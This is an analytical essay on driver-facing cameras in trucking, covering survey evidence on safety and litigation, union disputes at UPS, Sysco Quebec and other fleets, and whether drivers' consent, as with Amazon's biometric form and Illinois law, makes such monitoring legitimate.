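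The association opposes other forms of monitoring besides cameras. It fought a federal proposal to require electronic identifiers on trucks and opened its comments with the first line of George Orwell's *1984*, Land Line reported. It has also warned the Department of Transportation against "unproven and unreliable AI innovations", according to *OOIDA calls for artificial intelligence safety and oversight in trucking* in Today's Trucking.

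Levy and OOIDA are right that a camera doesn't shorten a nine-hour wait at a warehouse. But a carrier can both change its schedules and install drowsiness alarms, and the Australian results suggest that the alarms would prevent some crashes even if pay stayed the same. Their argument is much stronger against using the data to punish drivers, since a driver who gets a written warning for drowsiness is not to blame if the dispatcher's schedule left no time to sleep.

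Levy goes further and says that monitoring fails even as a safety measure, because truck crashes rose after electronic logs became compulsory. The research on the mandate does not support such a general claim, since crashes rose among independent owner-operators but not at the large carriers.

### The case that carriers and insurers make

Carriers reply that the camera protects the driver. Rob Penner, chief executive of Bison Transport, which had 2,600 tractors, told FreightWaves in 2022 that drivers who oppose the inward-facing camera often own a dash cam, so they understand how video can help them. He found it hard to see why they would want a camera facing the road but not one facing them. Drivers would answer that their own dash cam doesn't film them and that they decide who sees the footage.

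In ATRI's 2023 report, respondents said that driver-facing footage, when available, exonerates the driver in 52% of insurance claims and 49% of lawsuits. They said it proves negligence in 38% of claims and 39% of lawsuits, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

These percentages are estimates from a survey, not counts from case files. ATRI asked insurance and legal experts how often the footage had helped or hurt. The legal experts were outside defence lawyers, companies' own lawyers, and specialists in litigation, claims or risk management. Most had more than 20 years of experience, so their estimates deserve some trust. But people remember striking cases better than ordinary ones, and the group did not include lawyers for injured people, who might have answered differently.

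Even if the estimates are accurate, they support driver-facing cameras less strongly than they first appear to. On the insurers' figures, driver-facing footage helps the driver about 1.4 times as often as it hurts. On the legal experts' figures for road-facing footage in lawsuits, the ratio is 1.75. Most drivers already accept the road-facing camera, so they need to know how often the driver-facing camera clears someone whom the road-facing one would not have cleared. In the red-light example, the road-facing footage was already enough to clear the driver. The driver-facing camera could help more in other cases, such as when the other side accuses the driver of texting, but the survey did not measure how often that happens.

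Transport Topics also cites an estimate that 86% of cases with driver-facing footage end in a settlement instead of a trial. Most civil lawsuits settle anyway, so the figure is weak evidence of the cameras' effect without a comparison to cases that lack such footage.

Wendt reports that drivers who had been through a lawsuit involving driver-facing footage viewed the cameras more favorably. This partly supports the carriers' case, though drivers whose footage proved negligence may have lost their jobs and so be less likely to answer a survey of truckers.

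Insurers gave the footage 7.1 out of 10 for its help in resolving claims, while drivers gave it 4 for litigation. Part of the gap may come from what each side has at stake. A clip that shows the driver was at fault still helps an insurer settle early and avoid a costly trial, but it could end the driver's career.

### What goes with higher approval

ATRI's survey allows a few comparisons between drivers who work under different policies. Recommendations on other policies come from drivers' suggestions or researchers' advice.

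| Policy | Kind of evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Recording only around events | Comparison of drivers | Approval 22% higher than with continuous recording |
| Using clips for coaching, initial training and safety programmes | Comparison of drivers | Approval 87% higher than where carriers did none of the three |
| Camera off when parked | Suggestions and advice | Second most common suggestion in ATRI's survey |
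| Clear rules on who may watch | Suggestions and advice | No measured effect |
| Drivers' access to their own clips | Suggestions and advice | No measured effect |
| Praise and rewards as well as correction | Suggestions and advice | Six of 24 focus-group drivers proposed rewards |
| Involving drivers before installation | Suggestions and advice | No measured effect |

The increase of 87% sounds large, but the starting point is very low. According to Leslie, approval rose as carriers added more of the three uses, so drivers at carriers with none of them presumably scored the cameras below the overall average of 2.24. An 87% increase from there gives at most:

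2.24 × 1.87 = 4.2 out of 10

So even the carriers with the most approved practices probably failed to persuade the average driver. Recording only around events made even less difference to how drivers rated the cameras on privacy. Drivers with event-based cameras rated them 1.86, while those with continuously recording cameras rated them 1.58.

These comparisons also cannot show that the policy caused the higher score. A carrier that uses clips to train people may treat its drivers better in other ways, and Leslie himself says the relationship between driver and carrier comes before the camera. Drivers are likely to see a camera as help if they already trust the company, and as another way to catch them out if they don't. A carrier that adopted the same policy without its drivers' trust might benefit much less.

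ATRI sorted drivers' own suggestions into ten groups. The most common were to view footage only after a crash and never use it for coaching (18.8%), to turn the camera off when the truck isn't moving (16.7%), and to give drivers full control of it (13.7%). These three make up about half of all the suggestions, and each would reduce what the company can see. The ten shares add up to about 100%, so they seem to show how often drivers suggested each change, not how many drivers would welcome it. For instance, the 3.3% for better communication doesn't mean that the other drivers are satisfied with how their companies communicate.

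The top suggestion conflicts with the survey's comparison, in which drivers liked the cameras more when carriers used the clips for coaching and training. The two results could both be right if drivers expect coaching to be a telling-off until they have had a good coach, or if the drivers asking for it to stop are the ones who have had bad coaches. A carrier that gave up coaching would risk losing some of the cameras' safety benefit, because much of the evidence that they reduce risky driving comes from programmes that included coaching.

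Turning the camera off when the truck is parked reduces safety far less, since a parked truck rarely causes a crash. Many drivers said they wanted a shutter they could close by hand so they could see for themselves that the camera was blocked. In the focus groups, eight of the 13 commercial drivers wanted a light to show when the camera was recording, and four wanted the camera linked to their electronic logs, which already show when a driver is off duty.

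ATRI recommends restricting footage to people who need it and letting drivers see their own. Drivers asked for strict agreements about who watches what, and some proposed binding contracts or outside auditors. These measures could plausibly address the complaints about gossip and harassment, but ATRI did not report whether drivers under such rules rated the cameras higher.

Max Farrell, whose company WorkHound collects feedback from drivers for carriers, told FreightWaves that managers call a driver about one mistake but never about the "10 good things" the driver did in the previous five months. Camden and colleagues suggest using clips of good driving in coaching sessions and recognition schemes. They warn that research on financial rewards has produced mixed results, and suggest small rewards that a group of drivers helps to choose.

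The researchers recommend consulting drivers before the cameras go in and setting up an advisory group of respected drivers, who could help write the policy and review disputed clips. They also suggest giving drivers a chance to correct themselves before the system notifies a manager. Some trial evidence supports this suggestion, because the waySmart device worked that way and violations fell. But the trial tested the device's effect on driving, not what drivers thought of it. The researchers say they did not test whether any of their 12 recommendations reduces resistance.

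Penner doubted that explanation would do much. "You can communicate all you want," he said, and people would still have their own views. He expected drivers to change their minds as the cameras became standard. They may, or they may just stop complaining once they can't find a carrier without cameras. Some drivers who see no benefit in a device tamper with it, so a carrier whose drivers accept the cameras only grudgingly can lose some of the data it paid for.

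A 2026 survey by the vendor Teletrac Navman seems to support the advice on preparation. *Driver Trust Can Make or Break the Success of Fleet Safety Technology* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that 74% of drivers who felt well prepared rated coaching and feedback as highly effective, about three times the share among those who felt poorly prepared. This is weak evidence, because the company sells the technology and the same drivers rated both their preparation and the coaching, so a driver who likes the employer would tend to score both highly. The survey also measured whether drivers found coaching effective, not whether they accept being filmed.

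Lawyers and drivers want some of the same things for different reasons. In ATRI's survey, 88% of legal experts preferred event-based cameras, and some recommended removing sound recording. They also warned against coaching drivers over trivial matters. A manager who records every adjustment of the radio annoys the driver and creates a file that an opposing lawyer can use. But event-based cameras also have a drawback in court, since 77% of the legal experts had known one to miss important behaviour.

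Drivers want less discipline, while legal experts consider some of it necessary, according to Leslie. A carrier that sees a driver texting week after week and does nothing will have trouble explaining this to a jury. About 6% of the drivers' suggestions were to film only new drivers and those with recent safety problems. The legal experts saw a risk in this too, because a carrier would have to explain why a camera was off when a crash happened.

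### Do drivers quit over cameras?

Drivers often say they would leave over cameras, but there is little evidence on how many do. Camden and colleagues cite a 2016 industry poll in which 90% of drivers said they would not take a new job with a carrier that used driver-facing cameras. They contrast the poll with the experience of Sharp Transport, where only three of 150 drivers quit after the company installed cameras, and conclude that few drivers follow through.

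The poll was about taking a new job, while the Sharp figure counts drivers who quit. Quitting means finding another employer and perhaps losing seniority, but a driver who is already looking for work can skip the carriers with cameras. Sharp could have kept nearly all its drivers and still had fewer applicants. Sharp is also only one company, and carriers that lost a lot of drivers have less reason to publicise their losses.

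The poll is also ten years old. Fortune (2015) reported that when Swift began installing cameras in 2015, drivers went to industry forums to call them excessive oversight and an invasion of privacy. Drivers who objected could then find plenty of large carriers without cameras. Now that several of the biggest carriers have put cameras in every truck, refusing is harder, so a low number of resignations today would not show that drivers have come to approve of them.

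Which drivers leave may matter as much as how many. Levy argues that the most experienced drivers object most and are the most likely to retire or change jobs, while newcomers have never worked any other way. ATRI's survey fits the claim that experienced drivers object more, since approval was 31% higher among drivers new to the industry. Neither source gives the number of experienced drivers who left because of monitoring. OOIDA has said that new technology forced out many experienced drivers, but it was referring to the cost of equipment, which falls on owner-operators and not on drivers whose employer buys the camera.

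If Levy is right, departures could cancel some of the safety benefit. Suppose a carrier has 100 drivers, and ten veterans leave when the cameras arrive. The carrier replaces them with novices who crash twice as often, and the cameras reduce everyone's crashes by 20%. With the carrier's original number of crashes set at 100, the new number is:

(90 × 1 + 10 × 2) × 0.8 = 88

In this invented example, crashes fall by 12% instead of 20%. A carrier might also lose some of its worst drivers, which would make the drop larger.

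ATRI's before-and-after study of carriers could have helped settle this. ATRI's *Driver-Facing Camera Data Collection Form* (2026) asks whether carriers use footage for discipline and whether the cameras have a privacy mode for off-duty periods, and ATRI plans a separate survey of carriers without the cameras. But the form doesn't ask how many drivers left or how hard it was to replace them. Most carriers already keep those records, so the question would have been easy for them to answer.

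## How have unions contested the cameras?

Unions have stopped some fleets from recording drivers, by contract at UPS and by arbitration at Sysco in Quebec. They have had less success against software that monitors the driver without saving video. In other Canadian cases, arbitrators let the cameras stay because the truck or its load was dangerous. Neither the unions nor the companies showed how the cameras affected the number of crashes at UPS or Sysco.

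### UPS and the device it calls a sensor

The Teamsters, a union with 1.3 million members, were arguing with UPS about monitoring long before cameras arrived. FreightWaves' *UPS testing of telematics tools draws ire of union dissident group* reports that UPS had used telematics for more than 20 years, and that drivers complained that managers used the data to harass them about how long they spent at a stop or took to reach the next one. The contract stopped UPS from firing a driver solely because of such data, but Teamsters for Democratic Union's *UPS Installs On-Truck Surveillance Cameras* points out that it still allowed lesser discipline.

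The camera dispute began when UPS put Lytx DriveCam units in its delivery vans at four centres in Texas and Oklahoma. *UPS using AI surveillance cameras from Lytx to monitor drivers* (2025) dates the first installations to 2020. It was published by WSWS, a socialist site hostile to both UPS and the union's leaders. UPS told FreightWaves that it was testing a road-facing camera and an in-cab sensor that sounded an alert so drivers could correct themselves. UPS said the sensor had no video or audio capability.

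Teamsters for a Democratic Union (TDU), a dissident group inside the Teamsters union, warned in *UPS Installing Cameras Inside Package Cars* that a DriveCam has a driver-facing camera and can record continuously or even stream live. The group started a petition and urged the union to use its contractual right to bargain over new technology. The union's leaders said they were investigating and passed on UPS's assurance that the device could not film drivers.

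TDU had good reason to be suspicious. WSWS reports that UPS later told a Teamsters local in writing that it had disabled audio and inward-facing video recording, which implies that the device was capable of both. Unless UPS had changed the hardware in the meantime, its first assurance was wrong about what the device could do, even if nobody was recording.

By 2023 the cameras were an issue in national contract talks at UPS. The demands behind a strike vote that June included removal of the cameras and more full-time jobs, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. UPS maintained that it did not record audio or video of drivers in its vans.

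### What the 2023 contract allows

UPS and the Teamsters reached a deal in July 2023 that runs to July 2028. Under Article 6, Section 6 of the Teamsters' *National Master United Parcel Service Agreement* (2023), "Vehicles may not be equipped with inward-facing cameras." The section also bans audio recording and videotaping in the cab. If a device contains a driver-facing camera, its functions must be "disabled and rendered inoperable to prevent recording and monitoring of in-cab activities". The union can ask UPS for proof.

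The same paragraph allows "driver-facing sensors" for "triggering in-cab audible alerts related to distracted driving". UPS may also use the sensors to identify what new drivers need coaching on, but only during their initial training or 30-day probation. It may not use them in "any phase of a disciplinary process". Sensor data can count against a driver on probation, but it cannot be the only reason for disqualifying them.

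UPS may not use road-facing video for discipline either. The protection against GPS and telematics data is weaker. UPS may not discipline an employee based "solely" on that data, except for dishonesty, but a manager who also has a witness can still use it. Solomon reported that Sean O'Brien, the union's president, left out this qualification when he said that "UPS cannot use data from any type of technology to discipline drivers". The Teamsters' summary for members (2023) said that UPS would use the sensors only to train new drivers, although the contract lets the sensors sound alerts for everyone.

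Smaller agreements had already restricted cameras. TForce Freight, formerly UPS Freight, had agreed not to install inward-looking cameras and not to use outward-looking ones for discipline. A 2022 deal covering 3,500 Teamsters at DHL used the same phrase, "disabled and rendered inoperable", according to Teamsters for a Democratic Union.

The UPS deal keeps the alert but gives up the record for drivers past probation. The clause covers distraction, where the evidence for alerts alone is weak, so UPS may have given up much of the safety benefit, although it can still coach drivers on what a supervisor sees in person. The same compromise would be a good one for drowsiness.

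### Enforcing the contract

*Outward Cameras and In-Cab Sensors*, by Teamsters for a Democratic Union (TDU), says members in some areas reported that managers were calling drivers into the office over sensor alerts. TDU called this a clear violation for drivers past probation and told them to file grievances, which are formal complaints under the union contract. It did not say how many cases there were or how any grievances were resolved.

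UPS gave a different account in its letter to the local, as quoted by WSWS. It said that since September 2023 the alerts had gone "to the driver only", and that the related data was not available in Lytx's online portal. If that was true everywhere, managers had no sensor data to act on. Some centres may have left the reporting switched on, or managers may have relied on other telematics and blamed the sensor.

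The exception for new drivers makes the rule harder to police. If UPS uses sensor reports to coach them, it has to turn the reports on for some drivers and off for others, but each sensor is attached to a van that a trainee and a twenty-year veteran may both drive in the same month. The union's right to ask for proof would be more useful if it included regular checks of the settings and of who had opened the data.

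Wayne Adkins, a driver, filed a grievance arguing that Lytx's inward-facing sensor is a camera. He took several Lytx units apart and found that the inward- and outward-facing parts both used CMOS image sensors, the type found in webcams and phones. Lytx's patents also call the inward-facing part a camera. One patent, written with unions' objections in mind, lists ways to block images of the driver, including one that hides the images from people but still lets software analyse them. WSWS reported the grievance in December 2025 but did not mention a ruling.

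Adkins is right about the hardware, since the software needs images to detect that a driver is looking away. It is less clear whether UPS broke the contract. The clause bans "monitoring" as well as recording, and software that checks where a driver is looking is monitoring in the ordinary sense. But the clause also permits driver-facing sensors that detect distraction, and arbitrators usually treat a specific permission as an exception to a general ban. UPS's reading of the contract is probably the better one. That would mean the union's leaders overstated what they had won when they announced that they had stopped driver-facing cameras.

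### Sysco Quebec and the need for a reason

In November 2012 the Quebec division of Sysco, a food distributor, fitted about 50 trucks with DriveCam recorders, which filmed both the road and the driver. Management formally told the union on 7 November that the system would be running by the 23rd. Beaulieu (2016), the arbitrator who decided the dispute, describes it in detail in *Syndicat des travailleurs et travailleuses de Sysco-Québec-CSN et Sysco Services alimentaires*.

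The recorder saved twelve seconds of video when it sensed a jolt. Lytx's analysts in San Diego sorted the clips, and the operations director in Montreal watched 50 to 60 a week. He thought 15% to 20% of them called for a talk with the driver. He kept the clips out of drivers' personal files, and Sysco disciplined nobody over them.

Drivers still felt spied on. They said potholes and loading docks set off the recorder, and the union gave them notebooks to log each time it happened. Some hung a cap over the lens or taped over it. One clip, triggered by a pothole, showed a driver holding a phone. He said he was talking to a supervisor, who wanted to know why he had not yet reached the customer.

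In February 2013 the union, which belongs to the Quebec labour federation CSN, filed a grievance. It asked for an immediate end to the system, $50 for each day that Sysco continued to use it, and damages. The union could accept a camera facing the road, but it objected to filming people in a cab where they also ate lunch and took breaks, when Sysco already tracked them by GPS, on-board computer and handheld scanner.

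Drivers also testified that the recorder distracted them. One said he looked at it for a second or two whenever its red light came on. At 50 km/h, a truck travels about 14 metres every second. Removing the light would solve that problem but also take away a signal that many drivers want.

Sysco replied that it wanted to prevent crashes, train drivers and clear those who were not at fault. It had some good examples, including one involving the union's president, Serge Monette, who testified against the cameras. A clip had helped to clear him after his truck slid on ice and damaged a building. He was on the phone during the manoeuvre, but the director concluded that he could not have prevented the accident. The union answered that drivers had reported such accidents themselves within minutes and were plainly not to blame.

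Lytx supplied figures showing that the severity of risky events had fallen by 38% at Sysco in Canada and 64% in the United States. These figures were weak evidence because Lytx's staff had prepared them for the hearing without allowing for weather or drivers' experience, and the company's witness could not explain why events had risen for part of 2013. The figures also covered Sysco's other sites, and in Quebec the director had stopped meeting drivers for most of 2013 because of the grievance.

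### The test that Sysco failed

Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms protects privacy and entitles workers to fair and reasonable working conditions. Beaulieu relied partly on a 1999 Court of Appeal ruling about the tyre maker Bridgestone/Firestone, which dealt with surveillance of an employee outside work. *La vie privée au travail en 2019* (Massé-Lacoste, 2019) lists the ruling's conditions. Surveillance must serve a real business need, be necessary, and be as limited and unintrusive as possible. The employer must already have serious grounds when it decides to watch someone, and cannot justify the decision by what it later finds.

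Beaulieu also drew on a 2013 decision in which the Supreme Court of Canada rejected random alcohol tests at a paper mill. The court held that a dangerous workplace did not by itself justify such a policy. The employer also needed evidence of a heightened risk, such as a general drinking problem among the staff.

She accepted that Sysco had not installed the cameras to punish anyone. But the company had not shown that its drivers had an unusual number of accidents or any particular safety problem. It could have tried more training, paired at-risk drivers with a colleague, made surprise checks, or used only road-facing cameras. Managers saw only short clips, but the driver was always in the camera's view. On 12 May 2016 she ordered Sysco to remove the cameras within ten days. She awarded no money at that point but kept the power to rule on damages.

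Sysco challenged the award, but the Quebec Superior Court refused to overturn it in 2017. Lytx called the ruling "fact-specific and unique to Sysco" (Straface, *Sysco Quebec ordered to remove driver-facing cameras*). Heather Devine, a transport lawyer, told Straface that the drivers were short-sighted, because people tend to blame the truck driver after a crash and the video could prove that the driver was paying attention. She compared the cab to an open-plan office, where people watch each other work all day. However, office workers can usually see who is watching them, and their colleagues do not keep video clips of them for months.

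Sysco's lawyer made the better objection that the company could not prove unsafe driving before it had cameras to record it. Crash records don't fully solve this problem for a small fleet. At the US average rate, a fleet of 50 trucks each driving 30,000 miles a year would have less than one police-reported preventable crash a year. It could go years without a pattern that an arbitrator would recognise, even if cameras would be worth having. Still, a company can keep records of scrapes, complaints and insurance claims, and Sysco did not use such records to show that it had a problem.

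### Dangerous trucks and dangerous loads

Other Canadian employers won. In 2012 an arbitrator in British Columbia, Rod Germaine, accepted DriveCam recorders in the rubbish trucks of BFI Canada, a waste company. In 2014 Louise Viau did the same for trucks carrying liquid and gaseous hydrogen for Linde, an industrial gas supplier. The local Teamsters union opposed the employer in both cases. According to Plante (2025), a decision by Quebec's privacy regulator, these disputes depended largely on whether the vehicle or its load was inherently dangerous. Later rulings also treated concrete mixers as inherently dangerous, because a loaded mixer has a high centre of gravity and carries more than its own weight.

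Cameras are easy to justify on a hydrogen tanker, since a crash could cause a fire or an explosion. Treating rubbish trucks differently from food trucks is harder to justify. In the BFI case, the arbitrator noted that rubbish trucks are heavy, manoeuvre in tight spaces and share the road with cyclists and pedestrians. All of that is also true of a Sysco truck delivering food in Montreal, and its cargo doesn't make it any less dangerous to a cyclist.

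Plante took a broader view of danger in a case about Crane Supply, a pipe and valve wholesaler, accepting that a heavy vehicle poses a particular risk whatever it carries. Crane put two-way cameras in all its delivery vehicles around February 2023, and the regulator investigated after a complaint. AI software detected phone use, smoking and unfastened seat belts, and branch managers received a daily report without images.

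Unlike Sysco, Crane also gave the regulator a list of incidents. It contained 14 from across Canada in less than seven months, ranging from a parking ticket to collisions, and two had caused more than $25,000 in damage. Together with the danger of heavy trucks, this was enough to show a real safety concern, so employers may not need much evidence.

Crane failed at the next step because Plante concluded that it had not done enough to limit the intrusion. Its cameras recorded continuously from when the engine started until 20 minutes after it stopped, and the company kept the video for 14 days. The extra 20 minutes meant that the cameras could film drivers on their breaks. Plante found that Crane had not seriously considered a system that saved only a few seconds around an event. A Crane vice-president first said he didn't think such a system was available, then objected that crashes do not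 always involve braking. Plante found this unconvincing.

The two Quebec decisions use "continuous" in different ways. Beaulieu objected that Sysco's lens was always on the driver, even though the recorder saved only twelve seconds at a time. Plante described the same kind of recorder as the less intrusive alternative to Crane's. The difference matters more with AI, because a camera has to analyze images constantly to detect a phone but doesn't have to keep them. An alert-only device like UPS's would have a good chance of passing under Plante's approach, but under Beaulieu's a driver could still object to being in view all day.

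### Bans, discipline, design and pay

| Dispute | Aim | Means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPS, 2020–23 | Remove driver-facing cameras and limit discipline | National contract talks and a strike vote | Recording banned, distraction alerts allowed |
| DHL, 2022 | Protection from driver-facing cameras | National contract | Driver-facing recording and monitoring disabled |
| Sysco Quebec, 2012–17 | Remove the cameras, with payment for each day of use | Grievance arbitration | Removal |
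| BFI, 2012, and Linde, 2014 | Challenge the cameras | Grievance arbitration | Cameras stayed |
| Crane Supply, 2023–25 | Complaint about the system | Privacy regulator | Steps to limit the intrusion found inadequate |

A ban is the easiest of these aims to check, because a driver can see whether there is a lens in the cab. If a union accepts a device with some functions switched off, it must trust the employer's settings or find a way to inspect them. But a full ban rules out a drowsiness alarm that might save the driver's life.

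Limits on discipline preserve more of the safety benefit because supervisors can still coach drivers. They address drivers' fear that a clip will get them fired, but do little for those who don't want to be filmed at all. Sysco's drivers still wanted the cameras removed even though the company had disciplined nobody.

Unions have had less say over how the systems work. Under the 2023 contract, UPS must give 45 days' written notice and meet the union before it introduces technology that significantly changes the work, except in an emergency. UPS also acknowledges that "there have been problems with the utilization of technology in the past", and agrees to meet about alleged misuse. These rights are weaker than those of works councils in Germany, which are elected by employees and can veto monitoring technology. At Sysco, management presented the recorder as a company-wide decision a couple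 of weeks before it went live, too late for drivers to influence where it pointed or what triggered it.

Pay was a small part of these disputes. The Sysco union demanded $50 a day as compensation for the system but still wanted it removed. At UPS, the union was negotiating over cameras alongside wages and full-time jobs, so it had to decide how much to give up on other issues for a stricter camera clause. Drivers might accept a bonus for being filmed, but it would not resolve complaints about false alarms or harassment.

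### Do camera bans cost lives?

Employers argue that when a union gets a camera removed, they lose a chance to correct a dangerous habit before someone dies. Sysco's lawyer said that a company shouldn't have to wait for accidents before it acts. The coaching trials and a 2020 study of two English companies with fleets of more than 250 vehicles give this argument some support. ENR reports that with driver-facing cameras, speeding incidents fell by 34% at one company and 28% at the other, and harsh braking fell by 17% and 5%. Coaching reduced harsh braking further. However, these figures are counts of risky driving, not crashes.

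The AAA Foundation's estimates give a rough idea of what a ban might cost. In its low estimate, video monitoring in every large US truck would prevent 112 deaths a year, over about 280 billion miles of driving. For a fleet like Sysco's, at the assumed 1.5 million miles a year, that comes to:

112 × 1.5 million ÷ 280 billion = 0.0006 deaths a year

That is one death in about 1,700 years, or one in about 640 years with the foundation's high estimate. An arbitrator who weighs one small fleet's safety against its drivers' privacy will see almost no lives at stake. If the same ruling applied to every fleet, it could lead to more than a hundred deaths a year. The estimate depends on an assumed reduction in crashes, but the difference in scale helps explain why the two sides can disagree about whether a ban is harmless or reckless.

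The unions' evidence is no better. At Sysco, the union won its grievance by showing that the company had not proved a safety problem, but it did not show that the cameras were useless. Sean O'Brien of the Teamsters told a Senate subcommittee that drivers for Amazon's freight contractors received violations at 70 times the rate of UPS's Teamsters, a figure he attributed to a 2022 *Wall Street Journal* investigation (*Testimony of Sean M. O'Brien*, 2025). This suggests that a fleet can be comparatively safe without recording its drivers, but the testimony does not mention cameras, and UPS drivers' better pay, additional training and much longer careers could also explain the difference.

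Road-facing cameras could resolve part of the dispute, since the Sysco union could accept one and the UPS contract permits them. Employers have the strongest case for adding a driver-facing camera where the danger is phone use or drowsiness, and using it only for alerts, without saving video, would meet at least some of the objections.

### Drivers without a union

The UPS contract does not cover drivers at non-union carriers, whose main way of objecting is to leave. Many do leave, though not necessarily over cameras. O'Brien put annual turnover at 80% to 90% among truckload carriers, which haul full trailers for one customer at a time, and at 10% to 15% among unionised carriers that combine smaller shipments. The two kinds of work differ, but drivers who expect to stay for decades have more reason to contest cameras than those who expect to leave within a year.

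Joining a union may not help drivers quickly. O'Brien complained that employers drag out talks with newly organised workers, and he backed a bill that would require employers to start bargaining within ten days. Contracting is another obstacle, because Amazon moves much of its freight through small companies that employ the drivers. A union that organised one of these companies would face an employer with little power over Amazon's rules. The van drivers who disputed Netradyne's alerts had a similar problem, because Amazon, not their employer, decided the appeals.

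US labour law protects some protests by workers who have no union contract, but it did not help a driver at Stern Produce who covered his camera during a lunch break. A supervisor told him not to cover it, and the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the law, sided with the driver. ENR reports that a federal appeals court overturned the board's decision because company policy required the cameras to stay on at all times.

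In Quebec, a driver can complain to the privacy regulator without going through a union, and a ruling can change the system for a whole fleet. But the process is slow, and Plante's decision came more than two years after Crane installed its cameras. Sysco's unionized drivers won their case, but waited three and a half years for the arbitrator's order and longer for the court to uphold it.

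## Can a driver's consent make monitoring legitimate?

A signature is good evidence that a driver agreed to monitoring only if the driver could have refused and kept the job. Most consent to cab cameras doesn't meet this condition. Illinois law requires a signature but lets employers make signing a condition of employment. Agreement through elected representatives gives drivers more bargaining power, although it also binds drivers who disagree. The best argument for monitoring drivers who object is that a tired or distracted driver endangers other people, but this argument justifies some kinds of monitoring much better than others.

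### Information, refusal and withdrawal

For consent to be valid, the driver must know what the system records, who will see it, what it may be used for and how long the carrier will keep it. The driver must also be able to refuse without a serious penalty and to withdraw consent later, because a policy that seemed harmless at hiring may seem less so after six months of disputes over recorded events. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires that consent be informed and freely given, and that withdrawing it be as easy as giving it.

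US law mostly doesn't require a driver's consent to a camera. According to *Do carriers need a driver’s permission to use a dashcam?* (2026), advice from the compliance company J. J. Keller, no state or federal law stops a carrier from installing cameras in its trucks, though the sleeper berth is off limits. The company tells carriers that a driver "always has the right to refuse", but also that their policy should include discipline for drivers who do. Owner-operators are in a slightly better position because they can negotiate the camera as a term of their contract, but the carrier can hire someone else.

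### Amazon's consent form

In March 2021, about 75,000 US drivers delivering Amazon parcels had to sign a "biometric consent" form or lose their jobs, according to Vice's *Amazon Delivery Drivers Forced to Sign ‘Biometric Consent’ Form or Lose Job* (2021). The form allowed Amazon to use a driver's photograph to confirm their identity and create biometric information. It also covered the van's location, speed, braking, turns and following distance.

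Amazon's camera policy allowed footage to be stored for up to 30 days, according to the digital rights group EFF. The Hill's *Senators question Bezos, Amazon about cameras placed in delivery vans* reports that the policy also allowed Amazon to use footage for employment decisions. HotHardware's *Amazon Forces Delivery Drivers To Agree To Constant Biometric Surveillance* quotes a clause that let outside providers "access, use and retain" drivers' personal information to provide services to Amazon.

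Amazon therefore informed drivers fairly well. A driver who read everything would have known that the camera could affect their job, but not how often it would be wrong. The complaints about mirror checks and imaginary stop signs came later that year.

Drivers could not freely refuse to sign the form or withdraw their consent later. The owner of one delivery company told Vice about a driver who refused to sign and said that Amazon "just micromanages them too much". The owner could not make an exception, and moving to another company would not have helped the driver, because Amazon set the rule for all of the roughly 800 companies that employed its drivers. The form made consent a condition of delivering Amazon packages, so a driver who withdrew it would have had to stop delivering them.

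Amazon defended the cameras on safety grounds. It said that in a 2020 pilot covering more than two million miles, accidents fell by 48%, driving without a seat belt by 60%, distracted driving by 45% and stop-sign violations by 20%. Amazon was still quoting the accident figure later in 2021, but its statement didn't include the number of accidents. At the US rate for large trucks, two million miles would produce about three crashes reported to police, though delivery vans have many scrapes that police never record. Even perfect figures could show only that the cameras were useful, and wouldn't establish that drivers had agreed to them.

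Legal experts told S&P Global (2021) that the plan was within state employment laws, which let employers monitor people at work. But the form may have weakened Amazon's claim that it does not employ the drivers. In a letter from Senator Murphy's office (2024), senators cited the compulsory forms in arguing that Amazon controls the drivers' working conditions, which would make it a joint employer.

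### Sign or find another job

EFF called Amazon's demand coercion. The best reply is that every job has conditions, and a driver who dislikes this one can work for another carrier. That reply is somewhat persuasive in trucking, because most fleets still had no driver-facing cameras in 2025 and many long-haul drivers change employers often. If enough drivers avoided carriers with cameras, those carriers would have to raise pay or remove the cameras. A driver with several offers who picks a carrier that openly uses cameras has consented in any ordinary sense.

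Consent can make monitoring legitimate only if drivers know about the camera before they accept the job and can find comparable work without one. A driver who learns about it ten years into the job may have to give up seniority or a convenient route to avoid it, and there are fewer jobs without cameras as more carriers adopt them. "Coercion" is roughly the right word when a driver has rent due and a week to sign, though it is too strong for a new driver with three offers.

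A carrier that wanted meaningful consent could let drivers refuse the driver-facing camera and drive a truck with only a road-facing one, at the same pay. If most drivers still chose the driver-facing camera, their signatures would be evidence of real consent. The carrier would have to accept that some of its riskiest drivers might refuse.

### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) is the strictest biometric privacy law in the United States. Ferrero (2025), in *Identifiable to Whom?*, traces it to the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, a company that stored thousands of shoppers' fingerprints. The act covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and scans of hand or face geometry. Before collecting any of these, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. It must also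 publish a schedule for destroying the data, and it may not sell them. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or for their actual losses if those are higher.

The act has strong disclosure rules but does little for a driver who wants to refuse. In employment, it defines a written release as one that an employee signs "as a condition of employment". This allows an employer to make the demand that EFF called coercion, although EFF praised the act in the same article that attacked Amazon's form. The act also sets a deadline for deleting the data but gives people no right to withdraw their consent.

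In practice, drivers can get compensation under the act when a company fails to obtain written consent. Lily Transportation, a carrier that used Samsara cameras, agreed to a settlement that covers only drivers who had not given written consent, according to Claim Depot's *Lily Transportation Driver-Facing Camera Settlement*. A driver who had signed because the job depended on it would get nothing. However, signed forms don't always prevent a lawsuit. In 2026, a judge let a former Universal Intermodal worker sue on behalf of a class that might include people who had signed, as Law360's *Universal Trucker Gets Class OK In Ill. Biometric Privacy Row* reported.

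### Does a camera that analyses a face identify it?

Software that detects drowsiness finds points on the face, such as the edges of the eyelids, and measures the distances between them, which it can do without identifying the driver. Face recognition turns the face into a string of numbers and looks for a match among stored faces. The suit against Samsara concerned its Camera ID feature, which recognises drivers. According to the *Karling v. Samsara Inc. Settlement Agreement*, the plaintiff alleged that Samsara collected biometric identifiers when customers turned the feature on.

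The claim against Lytx was harder to fit to the act. FreightWaves' *Each driver’s payout in Lytx Illinois biometrics case* quoted the original complaint, which said that Lytx scanned drivers' faces and used algorithms to "identify the driver's actions", which is different from identifying the driver. CDLLife's *Judge approves $4.25 million payout in Lytx trucker face scan lawsuit* reported that Lytx denied that the act applied to its technology.

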